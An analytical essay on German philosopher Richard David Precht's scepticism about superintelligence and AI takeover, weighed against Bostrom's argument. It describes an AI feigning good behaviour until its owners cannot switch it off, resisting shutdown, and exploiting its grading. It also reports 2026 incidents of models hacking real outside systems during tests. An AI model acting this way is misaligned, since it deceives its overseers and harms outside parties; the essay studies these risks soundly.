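# Richard David Precht on superintelligence and existential risk from AI

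## What has Precht said about superintelligence, and where?

Richard David Precht, born in Solingen in 1964, is a German philosopher and bestselling author who thinks both hopes and fears about superintelligent AI distract from harms already under way. He took his doctorate in German studies at Cologne in 1994, with a thesis on the novelist Robert Musil, and worked in those years as an assistant in a cognitive science research project. He became famous in 2007 with *Wer bin ich – und wenn ja, wie viele?* (Who Am I – and If So, How Many?), an introduction to philosophy that sold more than a million copies. Since 2012 he has hosted *Precht*, a talk show on the public television channel ZDF, which advertises prominent guests from politics, society and culture. He also has a weekly podcast, *Lanz & Precht*, with the television presenter Markus Lanz. Goldmann, the publisher of Precht's *Auserzählt?*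 (2026), bills the podcast as a number one and says his books have been translated into more than 40 languages. He was an honorary professor at the Leuphana University of Lüneburg from 2011 to October 2023, and is still an honorary professor of philosophy and aesthetics at the Hanns Eisler music academy in Berlin.

The main source for Precht's views on superintelligence is his book *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* (2020) (Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life). Few academic writers on AI reach as many people in Germany as he does. Kirschfeld (2020) gave this reach as the reason for answering him in *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*, a hostile review for the magazine *Cicero*. Kirschfeld noted that the book had spent weeks on the *Spiegel* bestseller list and that Precht's views shape public opinion.

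### Three terms

Superintelligence here means a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Even a very strong chess program doesn't meet it, because chess is only one domain. The definition concerns only performance, so a system that outperformed people at nearly everything would qualify even if it felt nothing and didn't understand what it was doing. This matters for Precht because he mostly argues about what machines understand.

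A literary agency's English summary of Precht's *Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life* describes the technology companies' goal as a "super intelligence" that can do everything humans can, only "optimized". This is a lower standard than Bostrom's, since a machine could meet it by matching people in every ability and improving on them slightly.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Possible causes include an asteroid, a pathogen or a nuclear war. When AI is the cause, the scenario is usually a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. Such a takeover could count as existential even if nobody died, provided people never regained power.

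Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Proposals range from performance-enhancing drugs and brain implants to scanning a brain and running the result on a computer. Precht treats transhumanists and believers in superintelligence as more or less one group. In the 2020 book he describes the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Frank Tipler and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge as all spinning tales of artificial superintelligence, human immortality and the rapid settlement of the cosmos. The groups do overlap, but a person can fear superintelligence without wanting to live on in a computer.

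### Three claims

Precht's position is easier to test once it is split into three claims:

- Superintelligence is unlikely in the foreseeable future.
- A machine takeover is "zutiefst unwahrscheinlich" (deeply unlikely).
- Attention belongs to harms that are nearer at hand.

Precht writes that AI has something to do with intelligence, hardly anything to do with *Verstand* (understanding) and not remotely anything to do with *Vernunft* (reason). He then calls it "ziemlich unwahrscheinlich" (fairly unlikely) that this will change in the foreseeable future. That forecast is about understanding and reason rather than superintelligence. It supports a forecast about superintelligence only if a machine must have understanding and reason before it can outperform people in almost every area. Precht appears to take this for granted, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require it.

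By contrast, Precht explicitly calls a machine takeover "deeply unlikely", though only in a parenthesis. It appears in a passage about ecological ruin, where he remarks that if intelligent machines should ever contest our existence "in künftigen Jahrzehnten" (in coming decades), there will not be much left for them to destroy. He gives no numerical probability.

The claim about attention is a judgement about priorities, not a prediction. The harm he considers nearer has also changed, from mainly the destruction of the natural world in 2020 to mainly the loss of culture in 2026.

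Any of these claims could be wrong while another is right. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 but people keep control of it, the verdict on takeover could still be right. A takeover might happen even if superintelligence never arrives, through large numbers of weaker systems that people have put in charge of weapons and power grids.

The claim about attention depends even less on the others. Someone can agree that a takeover is very unlikely and still want it studied, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. Someone else can think a takeover quite probable and still put climate change first, because we know what to do about it. The claims are therefore better judged separately than accepted or rejected together, even though Precht uses them to support one another, as when he treats the improbability of a takeover as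 a reason not to worry about it.

### The 2020 book

Precht calls the book an essay. Writing as a philosopher, he asks what AI does to our image of ourselves and how it affects our future self-realisation. He says in the foreword that the book will not explain how AI works technically or survey its uses. His questions are what meaning the technology gives to human life, what meaning it takes away, and where people must draw limits so that the future stays humane. The book does not offer a worked-out forecast of machine capabilities, and the forecasts in its opening chapters are asides.

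Precht wrote the book in the unusually warm winter of early 2020 and had not finished when the coronavirus brought public life to a halt. In the foreword, dated early April in Düsseldorf, he makes the pandemic part of his argument. He writes that the virus is waking the world from its "technotopischen Schlummer" (techno-utopian slumber). In his view, people had come to fear computer viruses more than real ones and were now learning again that they are vulnerable biological creatures, with no guidance from AI on what to do.

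The first chapter, "Zwei Linien" (Two Lines), opens with a panel at the 2019 lit.Cologne literature festival, where Precht, the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and the Green politician Robert Habeck discussed whether the earth could still be saved. Precht said he saw two great movements. One wants to break out of endless growth and will sooner or later have to overcome capitalism. Anyone who rejects that, he said, must accept the alternative of overcoming the human being, in which *Homo sapiens* sheds its biology and looks for its future on other data carriers, with the promise of immortality. Precht writes that the audience grew restless.

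He then tells the histories of computing and environmentalism side by side. In the summer of 1956, ten scientists met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. A few years later, the biologist Barry Commoner denounced the medical damage from nuclear weapons tests. By 1968 the United States had 700,000 computers, and environmental groups in four countries were joining to form Friends of the Earth. Personal computers and the first microprocessor appeared around the time of the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth. Precht continues the parallel to 2020, when, by his figures, the world had more than ten million robots, 400,000 elephants, 30,000 rhinoceroses and 20,000 lions.

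It bothers Precht that nobody ever seems to connect these two lines. People who debate AI hardly mention energy, raw materials or emissions, and people who debate the environment hardly mention how technology is changing the human species. He compares humanity to a madman who knows his cellar is on fire and works all the more feverishly on extending his attic.

The image of the burning cellar is a good one and supports the claim about attention, but it doesn't support the two forecasts, because a fire in the cellar is not evidence about whether the attic will hold.

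The chapter also shows that Precht takes existential risk seriously. He thinks there is a great danger that the present age will be the last one any human being knows about, because no chroniclers will come after it. This is an existential risk by the definition above. He differs from people who fear AI in where he thinks the danger comes from.

The book then turns to what sets people apart from machines. Precht argues that humans should stop seeing themselves as "das Andere der Natur" (the other of nature) and start seeing themselves as the other of artificial intelligence. According to the agency's summary, he later argues that morality grows out of emotional ties to the world, so nobody can program it into a machine, and that people most need meaning, which is more than a sum of happy moments. Kirschfeld quotes a passage on page 114 where Precht complains that the "Apostel der Superintelligenz"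 (apostles of superintelligence) have not heard the philosopher Günther Anders's warning that we take whatever we can do to be something we may, and even must, do.

Kirschfeld was surprised by the last ten pages, in which Precht welcomes AI for maintaining factory machines and for medicine. Precht says he wrote so little about such uses because they do not touch the question of the meaning of life. Kirschfeld took this as a sign that the book was one-sided, and as a description of AI research in 2020 it surely was. But the narrow focus fits the aim Precht announced in the foreword. His subject is the visionaries and their picture of the human being, so he had little reason to cover robotics laboratories in Stuttgart and Tübingen.

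### Chronology

Precht's statements on AI fall into two clusters, one around the 2020 book and one in the second half of 2026.

- 16 December 2017, interview in the magazine *Focus*. Silicon Valley's image of the human being, he said, is that of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) and not that of the Enlightenment. Paul, in *Anti-Aufklärung?*, quotes the line as the starting point for a defence of cybernetics. The complaint about a false image of humanity is thus older than the AI book.
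- 2018, *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker* (Hunters, Herdsmen, Critics). This book took on the digital society as a whole.
- 15 June 2020, Precht's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* (2020), 256 pages. It added the forecasts and the contrast with ecology.
- 17 August 2020, interview in *Der Spiegel*. He sharpened the point about cybernetics: Silicon Valley sees a person as a learning organism that works by reflex, no different from a laboratory rat. Kirschfeld replied that no cyberneticist had ever held this about human behaviour as a whole.
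- 2020, interview in the technology magazine *t3n*, under a headline in which he turns down eternal life in the cloud with a "Nein, danke!" He argued that a programmed system cannot act morally because it has no freedom. The account comes from RSM's *The Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a student's blog post, so the details deserve some caution. The student found the interview "a little reassuring" on the question of malicious robots, which is one small glimpse of how such remarks land.
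- July 2026, the podcast *Apokalypse & Filterkaffee*. According to Express' *Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial*, published on 23 July, he said that he had no "Terminator-Fantasien" but saw enormous potential for danger, chiefly to culture.
- October 2026, *Auserzählt?* (roughly, "Told Out?"), a 144-page essay that Goldmann announced for the 14th. The subtitle says that AI is abolishing culture, and the publisher's description starts from a machine that works more creatively than people do.
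- 10 November 2026, an award ceremony in Passau. He warned that children who get an answer to every question will lose their curiosity, as News.at's *Philosoph Precht* (2026) reported the next day.
- 16 November 2026, a long interview in the Austrian magazine *News*. He told the interviewer, Sichrovsky (2026), in *Richard David Precht über KI*, that the idea of AI turning on humanity was more of a "Gespensterdebatte" (a debate about ghosts).

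The 2020 forecasts have stayed in print. The sixth paperback printing, dated December 2025, still contains the phrases "deeply unlikely" and "fairly unlikely" and has a foreword about the first weeks of the pandemic.

Precht's view of an AI takeover has barely changed in six years, but his account of what machines can do has changed quite a lot. In 2020 he wrote that the lesson of the computer was not that it would soon replace us, and that its real use was to show us where it could not. In November 2026 he told Sichrovsky that AI was entering more and more occupations, was handling increasingly complex tasks, and could replace even photographers, simultaneous interpreters and web designers. The two statements are compatible if a machine can do an interpreter's job without understanding either language. Precht's position depends on that being possible, and on the lack of understanding mattering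 even when the work gets done.

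## Why does Precht doubt that machines will reach human intelligence?

Precht gives his reasons in the second chapter of the 2020 book, "Das Andere der künstlichen Intelligenz" (The Other of Artificial Intelligence), which is more about how people see themselves than about computers. For two and a half thousand years, Precht writes, people in the West defined themselves by *logos*, the reason, judgement and speech that set them above plants and animals. Now machines see, hear and calculate better than we do. Anyone who still measures people by *logos* has to conclude that people need upgrading, and Precht would rather use a different measure. He also offers two arguments, each about a page long, that machines will not catch up with us. One is drawn from the history of AI and the other from the nature of human thought.

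### The failed forecasts

Precht's historical argument is that AI visionaries have predicted since the 1960s that machines would match human intelligence within a decade, and have repeatedly been wrong. He thinks they failed because more precise pattern recognition and more powerful statistics are still a long way from "echte Intelligenz" (real intelligence). He therefore expects the current predictions to fail too.

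Precht traces the hope that machines will reach human intelligence back to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and prints a long extract from its proposal. The organisers assumed that people could describe every aspect of learning and intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. But in that extract they made a fairly modest promise, that ten people working for a summer could make significant progress on one or more problems, such as the use of language.

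In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had both been at Dartmouth, rashly predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess forecast came true 29 years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Precht dismisses the forecasters, though two pages earlier he quotes Simon approvingly on what computers do to our picture of ourselves.

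The event Simon and Newell predicted did happen, but later than they said. A record of failed forecasts is therefore hard to interpret, because a technology that is about to arrive can have the same record as one that never will. The failures are good evidence that AI researchers are bad at predicting dates, and a reason to discount their confidence, but they are much weaker evidence that machines can't reach human intelligence.

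Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of this. It assumes no prior knowledge of an event's yearly chance and lowers the estimate with each year the event fails to happen. Precht's book appeared 64 years after the Dartmouth workshop, and human-level AI had not arrived. The rule then gives it a 10 in 75 chance, or about 13%, of arriving in the following ten years, and a 30 in 95 chance, or about 32%, within thirty. This is crude, because it treats 1965 and 2020 as equally promising years although computers had become vastly faster. Still, the failures alone roughly support Precht's "fairly unlikely" if by the "foreseeable future" he means a decade, though much less so if he means a generation.

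Precht told Sichrovsky in November 2026 that for ten years he had advised parents not to let a child study computer science unless the child was brilliant, because run-of-the-mill programmers would die out. He said this was now happening. If he remembers correctly, he expected machines to take over a good deal of skilled mental work while he denied that they were intelligent in the human sense. So the failed forecasts can't be his only reason for doubting that machines will reach human intelligence. His doubt rests mostly on his explanation for the failures, which is that pattern recognition is the wrong kind of thing to produce it.

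### Emotion, intuition and values

In his second argument, Precht defines human intelligence as what you use when you don't know what to do, a saying he credits to the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. He writes that logic helps in only a few such cases, and only from a certain age. The rest is emotion, intuition, spontaneity and association. Common sense, in his view, is as much a feeling for the situation, shaped by values, as it is rationality.

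Precht argues that without feelings, we would not know what to use our understanding for. Someone who didn't care about any outcome could work out the consequences of every option and still have no reason to pick one. He extends this point to duty, which moral philosophers have often set against feeling, because our sense of duty is itself a feeling.

According to Precht, computers have none of this. They follow rules in a carefully bounded world, where a target function (a formula that scores outcomes) defines success in advance. They can't know what they know. Software can detect emotions and imitate them in a face or voice without having any. He concludes that people differ from their machines "nicht nur graduell, sondern prinzipiell" (in principle and not just in degree). If he is right, better pattern recognition won't close the gap.

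Precht's weakest premise is the one about rules, which he relied on again in a 2020 interview with *t3n*. According to RSM, he argued there that AI is programmed and so knows from the outset what to do, even if it finds creative solutions within its program. This was already a poor description of the best AI systems at the time. Developers write the training procedure and choose the target function, but the system acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, like the table tennis robot that Kirschfeld cited against the book. Precht's own first chapter mentions networks that learn from experience and generalise. By July 2026, according to Express, he was saying that we don't know exactly how AI learns, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that it knows from the outset what to do.

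The premise about the target function has held up better. People still decide what to reward a system for in training, even when they can't predict what it will learn.

### Verstand, Vernunft and AlphaGo

Precht does not define the terms in his ranking of intelligence, *Verstand* and *Vernunft*, though German readers will already have some definitions in mind. In Kant, *Verstand* is roughly the capacity to bring experience under concepts, and *Vernunft* the capacity to reason from principles and to ask about ends. Precht seems to use the words similarly. He calls our confusion over ecology and technology a "Vernunftkrise" (crisis of reason), because we no longer know what sensible progress would be. On this reading, a doctor needs intelligence to find a treatment that lowers a patient's blood pressure, *Verstand* to grasp what the treatment is for, and *Vernunft* to judge whether a frail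 patient of ninety should have it.

Precht's example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. He writes that AlphaGo did not remotely understand what it was doing and couldn't explain it either. It didn't grasp what Go is, let alone why people play it, or why people play at all.

All of this is true, as the program's design shows. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The networks had learned from human games and then from games the program played against itself. Nothing in the system represented that an opponent might be nervous or that people had loved the game for more than two thousand years.

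That ignorance did little to hurt AlphaGo's play, and it beat Lee four games to one. In the second game it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake and later admired. No programmer had written that move into the system. A human player who found it would have been credited with intuition, which Precht counts among the marks of human intelligence.

### The objection from performance

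Bostrom defines superintelligence only by performance, so engineers might still build one even if Precht is right about every point in the AlphaGo passage. Precht needs the premise that a system without understanding can't outperform people in virtually all domains, but he doesn't argue for it in the chapter. The book's epigraph, from the French poet Paul Valéry, is about a cyclone that can sweep away a city but can't unseal a letter or untie a knot. It's a good image of power without understanding, but it also shows that such power can be enormous.

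Whether the missing premise is plausible depends on what "understanding" means. It can mean the inner experience of having grasped something. A machine may well lack that, but it's unclear why this would affect its work. Understanding can also mean the ability to use a concept correctly in a new situation, notice when it no longer applies, and explain it to someone else. Lacking that ability would affect a machine's work, but we can test for it, and a machine might acquire it through training. Precht switches between the two meanings. He means an ability when he says that AlphaGo couldn't explain its moves, but an experience when he says that imitated emotion is not emotion.

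His point about feelings has a similar problem. Even if people need feelings to have goals, a machine could get its goals from a target function instead. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence.

A defender of Precht has a good reply if they read the Piaget saying as a claim about performance. Much valuable work comes without a target function. A scientist has to decide which question is worth two years, an editor which of forty findings the reader needs, and a minister what a reform should achieve. Their uncertainty about what to do is deeper than that of a Go player looking for a move, because nobody has settled what would count as winning. "Virtually all domains of interest" surely includes such work. If it requires a judgement that machines can't acquire, then machines will fall short of Bostrom's definition, whatever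 they feel.

If this version of the argument is right, AI should do very well where success is easy to check and noticeably worse where someone has to judge what success is.

### The record since 2020

In mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, machines have improved very quickly. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils, sets six problems over two sittings of four and a half hours each. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

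A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

The organisers look for problems that no standard procedure will solve, so contestants mostly begin without knowing what to do. Solving such a problem takes intelligence, according to the saying that Precht himself chose. He could answer that these were creative solutions within a program, since the organisers had posed the questions exactly and already knew that each had an answer. That is fair up to a point, but a "program" with room for problems that defeat many of the contestants no longer excludes much.

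Work without an exact question is harder to assess, because someone has to judge the result. Judging by his 2026 interview with Sichrovsky, Precht now thinks AI can replace photographers and web designers, whose work has to please a client and can't be scored by a formula. If machines can do these jobs, either the jobs require less judgement than Precht's defender supposes or machines have some judgement. Yet in the same interview Precht said that schools should teach understanding and train "Urteilskraft" (judgement), so he apparently still thinks people have to supply both.

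One familiar weakness of language models fits Precht's view better. When they grade texts, they tend to rate their own output above work that human readers consider just as good. That comes close to his complaint that computers don't know what they know. He also quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that AI can do nearly everything that takes "thinking" but hardly anything that people and animals do without thinking. Judging a text is partly something people do without thinking, since an experienced editor often sees which of two drafts is better before being able to say why.

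Still, this is weak support for a difference in principle, since plenty of intelligent people also overrate their own work. Machines might lag at judgement simply because of how they are trained. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any number of problems whose answers a program can check, but they have no such check for a good research question or a wise reform. If that explains the gap, better training could shrink it, which would make it a difference of degree.

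### Which of the 2020 statements survive

It is wrong to describe computers in general as rule-followers that know from the outset what to do, and the Olympiad results make that description very hard to defend. AlphaGo couldn't explain itself, but this is no longer true of machines in general. A model that writes out a proof explains why the result is true, even if it can't report how it found the idea. When Precht said that AI's abilities are "in keiner Form" (in no way) similar to human intelligence, he was talking about the AI of 2020, and he could hardly say the same about its mathematical abilities today.

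The forecast that change was "fairly unlikely" has to be judged separately for *Verstand* and *Vernunft*. If *Verstand* means the ability to use concepts correctly in new situations, the forecast had failed by 2025, at least in mathematics. The Olympiad did not test *Vernunft*, the judgement of which goals are worth pursuing, because the organisers had already chosen the goal, so that part of the forecast is still open.

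Precht's claims about emotion still stand, because proving a theorem doesn't show whether a machine feels anything. It is also still true that AlphaGo didn't know what Go is and that the early forecasters were wrong. But if nothing a machine achieves could count against the claim that it lacks feeling, then that claim gives no reason to expect the achievements to stop.

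## How does Precht answer Bostrom's hopes and fears?

In the first chapter of the 2020 book, Precht discusses Nick Bostrom in three sentences, one on Bostrom's hopes and two on his fears. Bostrom's own argument takes up fifteen chapters, and people often mistake it for a story about a robot revolt.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of his book, Bostrom (2014) attributes human dominance to a modest lead in general intelligence. Other animals have stronger muscles, but the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. If we built machines with more general intelligence than ours, our fate would depend on them in the same way. Bostrom expects this to go badly unless we take great care, and his argument has four steps.

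1. An intelligence explosion takes place. I. J. Good, the chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking group, explained how in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
2. The resulting system need not share our values. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence only measures how well an agent achieves the goals it has. An agent as clever as Einstein could want nothing except to count blades of grass.
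3. Whatever its final goal, the system has reason to seek certain means. This is instrumental convergence. A system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so nearly any goal is a reason to prevent both. Better technology and more resources also help with almost everything.
4. People lose control. Once a superintelligence with the wrong goal exists, it will stop us from replacing it or changing what it wants. We therefore probably get only one attempt.

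*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, adds the premise that a system seeking the earth's resources, including people, must also have the physical and cognitive means to bring them under its control.

Bostrom writes that many of his arguments are probably wrong, and he doesn't claim that a breakthrough is near. But he rejects the view that we can safely ignore the subject for now. He thinks it would deserve the utmost seriousness even if we knew that an intelligence explosion was fairly unlikely.

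In one example from *Superintelligence*, someone gives an AI a single goal that sounds entirely harmless. The AI must settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2014. More computing power improves its chances, so it acquires more computers. It can foresee that its owners will object when it starts taking over power stations and could switch it off, so it has reason to behave well until they no longer can. Then it turns the earth into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Even finding a proof might not stop it, because more hardware would let it check the proof again.

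The obvious remedy, telling the AI what else we care about, can fail if the AI takes our instructions too literally or if we leave something out. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a largely admiring review, repeats a warning from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. In a 2024 interview (Heil and von Wendt), Karl von Wendt, a science fiction author with a doctorate on AI, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if we forget to mention something that matters to us, the AI may push it to an extreme. For example, if clean air counts for nothing in the goal, the AI will give up all of it for the slightest gain in something that does count.

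### Doubts about the explosion

Critics have mostly challenged the intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While human developers do the work, the effort stays roughly constant. After what he calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work itself, so the effort grows with its ability. If the difficulty then stays the same, ability doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the growing effort, and progress stays steady, with no explosion.

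Brundage reports three doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental tools, which many people improve, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds up its progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit how far intelligence can increase. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent.

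Bengio has since moved much closer to Bostrom. According to von Wendt, Bengio expected in 2022 that human-level AI would take 20 to 50 years, but a year later he expected 5 to 20. In May 2023 he joined more than 200 other scientists in signing a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The cosmic endowment

Bostrom's hopes are as large as his fears. Humanity's "cosmic endowment" is his term for the matter and energy in the universe that our descendants could reach. Almost all of it now goes to waste. His essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) describes suns lighting and heating empty rooms. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support an enormous number of people living happy lives.

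Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. If the endowment stays usable for a billion years, waiting ten million years wastes about 1% of it. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point also reduces its value by about 1% on average. By this arithmetic, it would be worth waiting ten million years to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

In his later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and use the resulting wealth wisely. He asks what could still give life meaning once human labour is obsolete and nobody needs our efforts.

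### Precht on the hope

Precht quotes Bostrom, in German, as calling for a "barmherzigen und triumphalen" (merciful and triumphant) use of our cosmic inheritance. The demand for triumph sounds to him like one a Caesar would make. He is also alarmed that Bostrom's version of mercy addresses no social problem of our time, let alone an ecological one.

The complaint about Caesar is about the German wording. The English text of *Superintelligence* has "compassionate and jubilant", and "jubilant" means joyful, with no suggestion of conquest. The full sentence also gives two moral priorities, and Precht leaves out the first, which is to reduce existential risk.

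Precht's complaint about mercy is stronger. Even Brundage found the book's closing chapters abstract and lacking in concrete proposals. Bostrom does set out a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. That is a social demand, but a minister couldn't use it to decide policy on rents or rivers.

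This stems from a disagreement about whose interests count. Precht thinks that progress has to balance gains in human quality of life against losses of nature and resources, and that anything else is madness. Bostrom could accept such a balance, but he would include everyone who might ever live. There could be so many of these people that today's problems matter mainly for how they change humanity's chances of survival. By this reasoning, a famine that killed millions without endangering the species would matter little. Precht is right to find this alarming, and many philosophers do too. But he doesn't explain why possible future people should count for less, and his own fear that no human chroniclers will come after us is also a concern for people who don't yet exist.

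Precht's 2020 charge that Bostrom ignores human concerns is harder to defend now, because Bostrom later published *Deep Utopia*, whose subject is close to Precht's own.

### Precht on the techno-utopians

Precht includes Bostrom in a wider attack. He accuses Moravec, Minsky, Tipler and Vinge of announcing their visions like seers while failing to see both sides of the new machine age, just as they had failed to see both sides of the old one. He writes that in their perfect future no Arctic ice melts and no drought drives millions of people from their homes. He could excuse this naivety in the 1970s but finds it unforgivable in the 21st century.

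This charge seems broadly fair on ecology, but on the dangers of AI itself it is wrong about at least one of the four. In his 1993 essay on the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake us, Vinge named the physical extinction of humanity as a possible result.

In *Superintelligenz*, Bostrom too faults most of AI's pioneers for expecting human-level machines soon without considering that superhuman ones might follow, and for showing no concern about safety. He avoids the word "singularity" because of its techno-utopian overtones. His book opens with a fable in which sparrows decide to raise an owl that will help them build nests. Bostrom dedicates the book to one sparrow, Scronkfinkle, who asks whether they should first learn to tame an owl, but the others fly off to look for an egg.

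Precht also complains that the "apostles of superintelligence" ignored Günther Anders's warning against doing whatever we are able to do. Kirschfeld replied that Cyber Valley, the research network around Stuttgart and Tübingen, has an ethics board with a member from the climate movement Fridays for Future. But Cyber Valley's researchers were building robot arms and sensors, and Precht was criticizing people who talk about superintelligence. Bostrom is a better counterexample, since he often talks about superintelligence and his fable makes nearly the same point as Anders.

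Precht still had some reason to put Bostrom with the transhumanists. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of him for *The New Yorker*, covers his transhumanist past. But the sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, made the opposite complaint. He found Bostrom's idea of existential risk rather un-transhumanist, because Bostrom concentrates on preventing the worst and neglects what radical change might make possible.

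### Precht on the fear

Precht devotes two sentences to Bostrom's fear of an intelligence explosion that sets the whole world on fire. He replies that this would not take an evil AI directed against human beings. He expects "naheliegendere Brandrodungen" (slash-and-burn clearances closer to hand), rather than fires started by badly derailed computers, to decide humanity's fate in the coming decades.

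Bostrom would agree that the world can burn without an evil AI, since the AI in the Riemann example doesn't hate anyone. But Precht means that people are already burning the world down themselves, while Bostrom means that an indifferent machine could do it. Both can be true, because Precht's comparison is about which danger is closer. It gives no reason to think that any of Bostrom's four steps fails.

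The dangers from AI and climate change may not even be separate. Von Wendt points out that nearly any goal gives an AI a use for more computing power, which in the extreme case could mean gigantic server farms all over the world and rapid global warming. Someone could forbid that particular outcome in advance, but there may be other critical variables that we don't know about today, just as nobody knew that carbon dioxide was one when industrialisation began. This example would have suited Precht's book well, because it connects his two themes, technology and ecology.

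Precht doesn't answer the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence in the book's opening chapters. He returns to dangerous machines in a later chapter, which Monnerjan's English summary, *Richard D Precht Artifical Intelligence and the Meaning of Life*, covers in a part called "The evil machine". Precht may answer Bostrom there, though that title suggests he was thinking about malice.

### The July 2026 podcast

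Precht spoke directly about the idea of a malicious AI in July 2026, as a guest on the podcast *Apokalypse & Filterkaffee*. The host, Markus Feldenkirchen, began with the recent news that OpenAI had to explain itself after one of its AI systems got out of control and carried out hacking attacks on its own. He compared the system to a street thug who breaks in and goes on the rampage. According to Express, Precht answered that he had no "Terminator-Fantasien" and did not fear that an evil AI would become increasingly independent and one day enslave humanity.

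Precht was denying a claim that Bostrom doesn't make. In Bostrom's argument, the system needs a goal that differs from ours and enough power to pursue it, but no ill will. It probably wouldn't enslave anyone, because a machine that can do all the work itself has little need for human labor. Someone can therefore share Precht's view of *The Terminator* and still accept all four steps of Bostrom's argument.

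In the same conversation Precht said that we don't know exactly how AI learns, and that it seems we may at some point not even be able to master it. He had just discussed AI weapons, so he may have had those mainly in mind, though Express presents the remark as his general verdict on AI. Either way, he concedes part of Bostrom's argument. Von Wendt defines an uncontrollable AI as one that makes its own decisions and can thwart or evade every measure we take to correct or stop them. He adds that such an AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything. It might be unable to fry an egg and still manipulate people or spread through computer networks like a virus.

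Precht's statements that "we may be unable to master it" and that a takeover is "deeply unlikely" don't contradict each other. People can lose control of a system for a week, suffer terrible damage and then regain control, whereas a takeover has to last. To support both statements, Precht would need a reason to expect that people could recover control, but he gives none in the podcast, as Express reports it.

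### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described similar failures in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents during security tests, its models had broken into real outside systems. The company had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

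The models acted recklessly but did not conceal what they were doing, which fits Bostrom's picture of harm without malice. They carried on with their task despite signs that real people would be harmed. A search for evil intent would have found nothing, so it would not have prevented the break-ins.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for a takeover. Human error made them possible, and people found out what had happened and could respond. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the four cases required the models to improve themselves or resist being switched off. A defender of Precht could fairly call the incidents industrial accidents. But they weaken one older reason for calm. In 2024 von Wendt could still say that models such as GPT-4 were not agents in his sense, because they didn't make long-term plans and follow them systematically. A system that works its way into someone else's network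 is closer to being an agent in that sense.

### Two researchers

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. As Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. This doesn't involve malice either. A model that learns to get high scores has a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended, and the difference may become visible only when the model has more power.

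Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is among the best-known doubters. In 2024 Heil summed up his view of existential risk from AI as mostly wild speculation based on methodologically doubtful studies. In the essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that an intelligent machine won't have one unless somebody builds it in.

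This is a better argument than Precht's, because it at least explains why machines might lack the motives we fear. But it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, the idea that even a system with no survival instinct would avoid being switched off, because otherwise it couldn't finish its task. Experiments can test whether real systems will reason like that, and how strongly.

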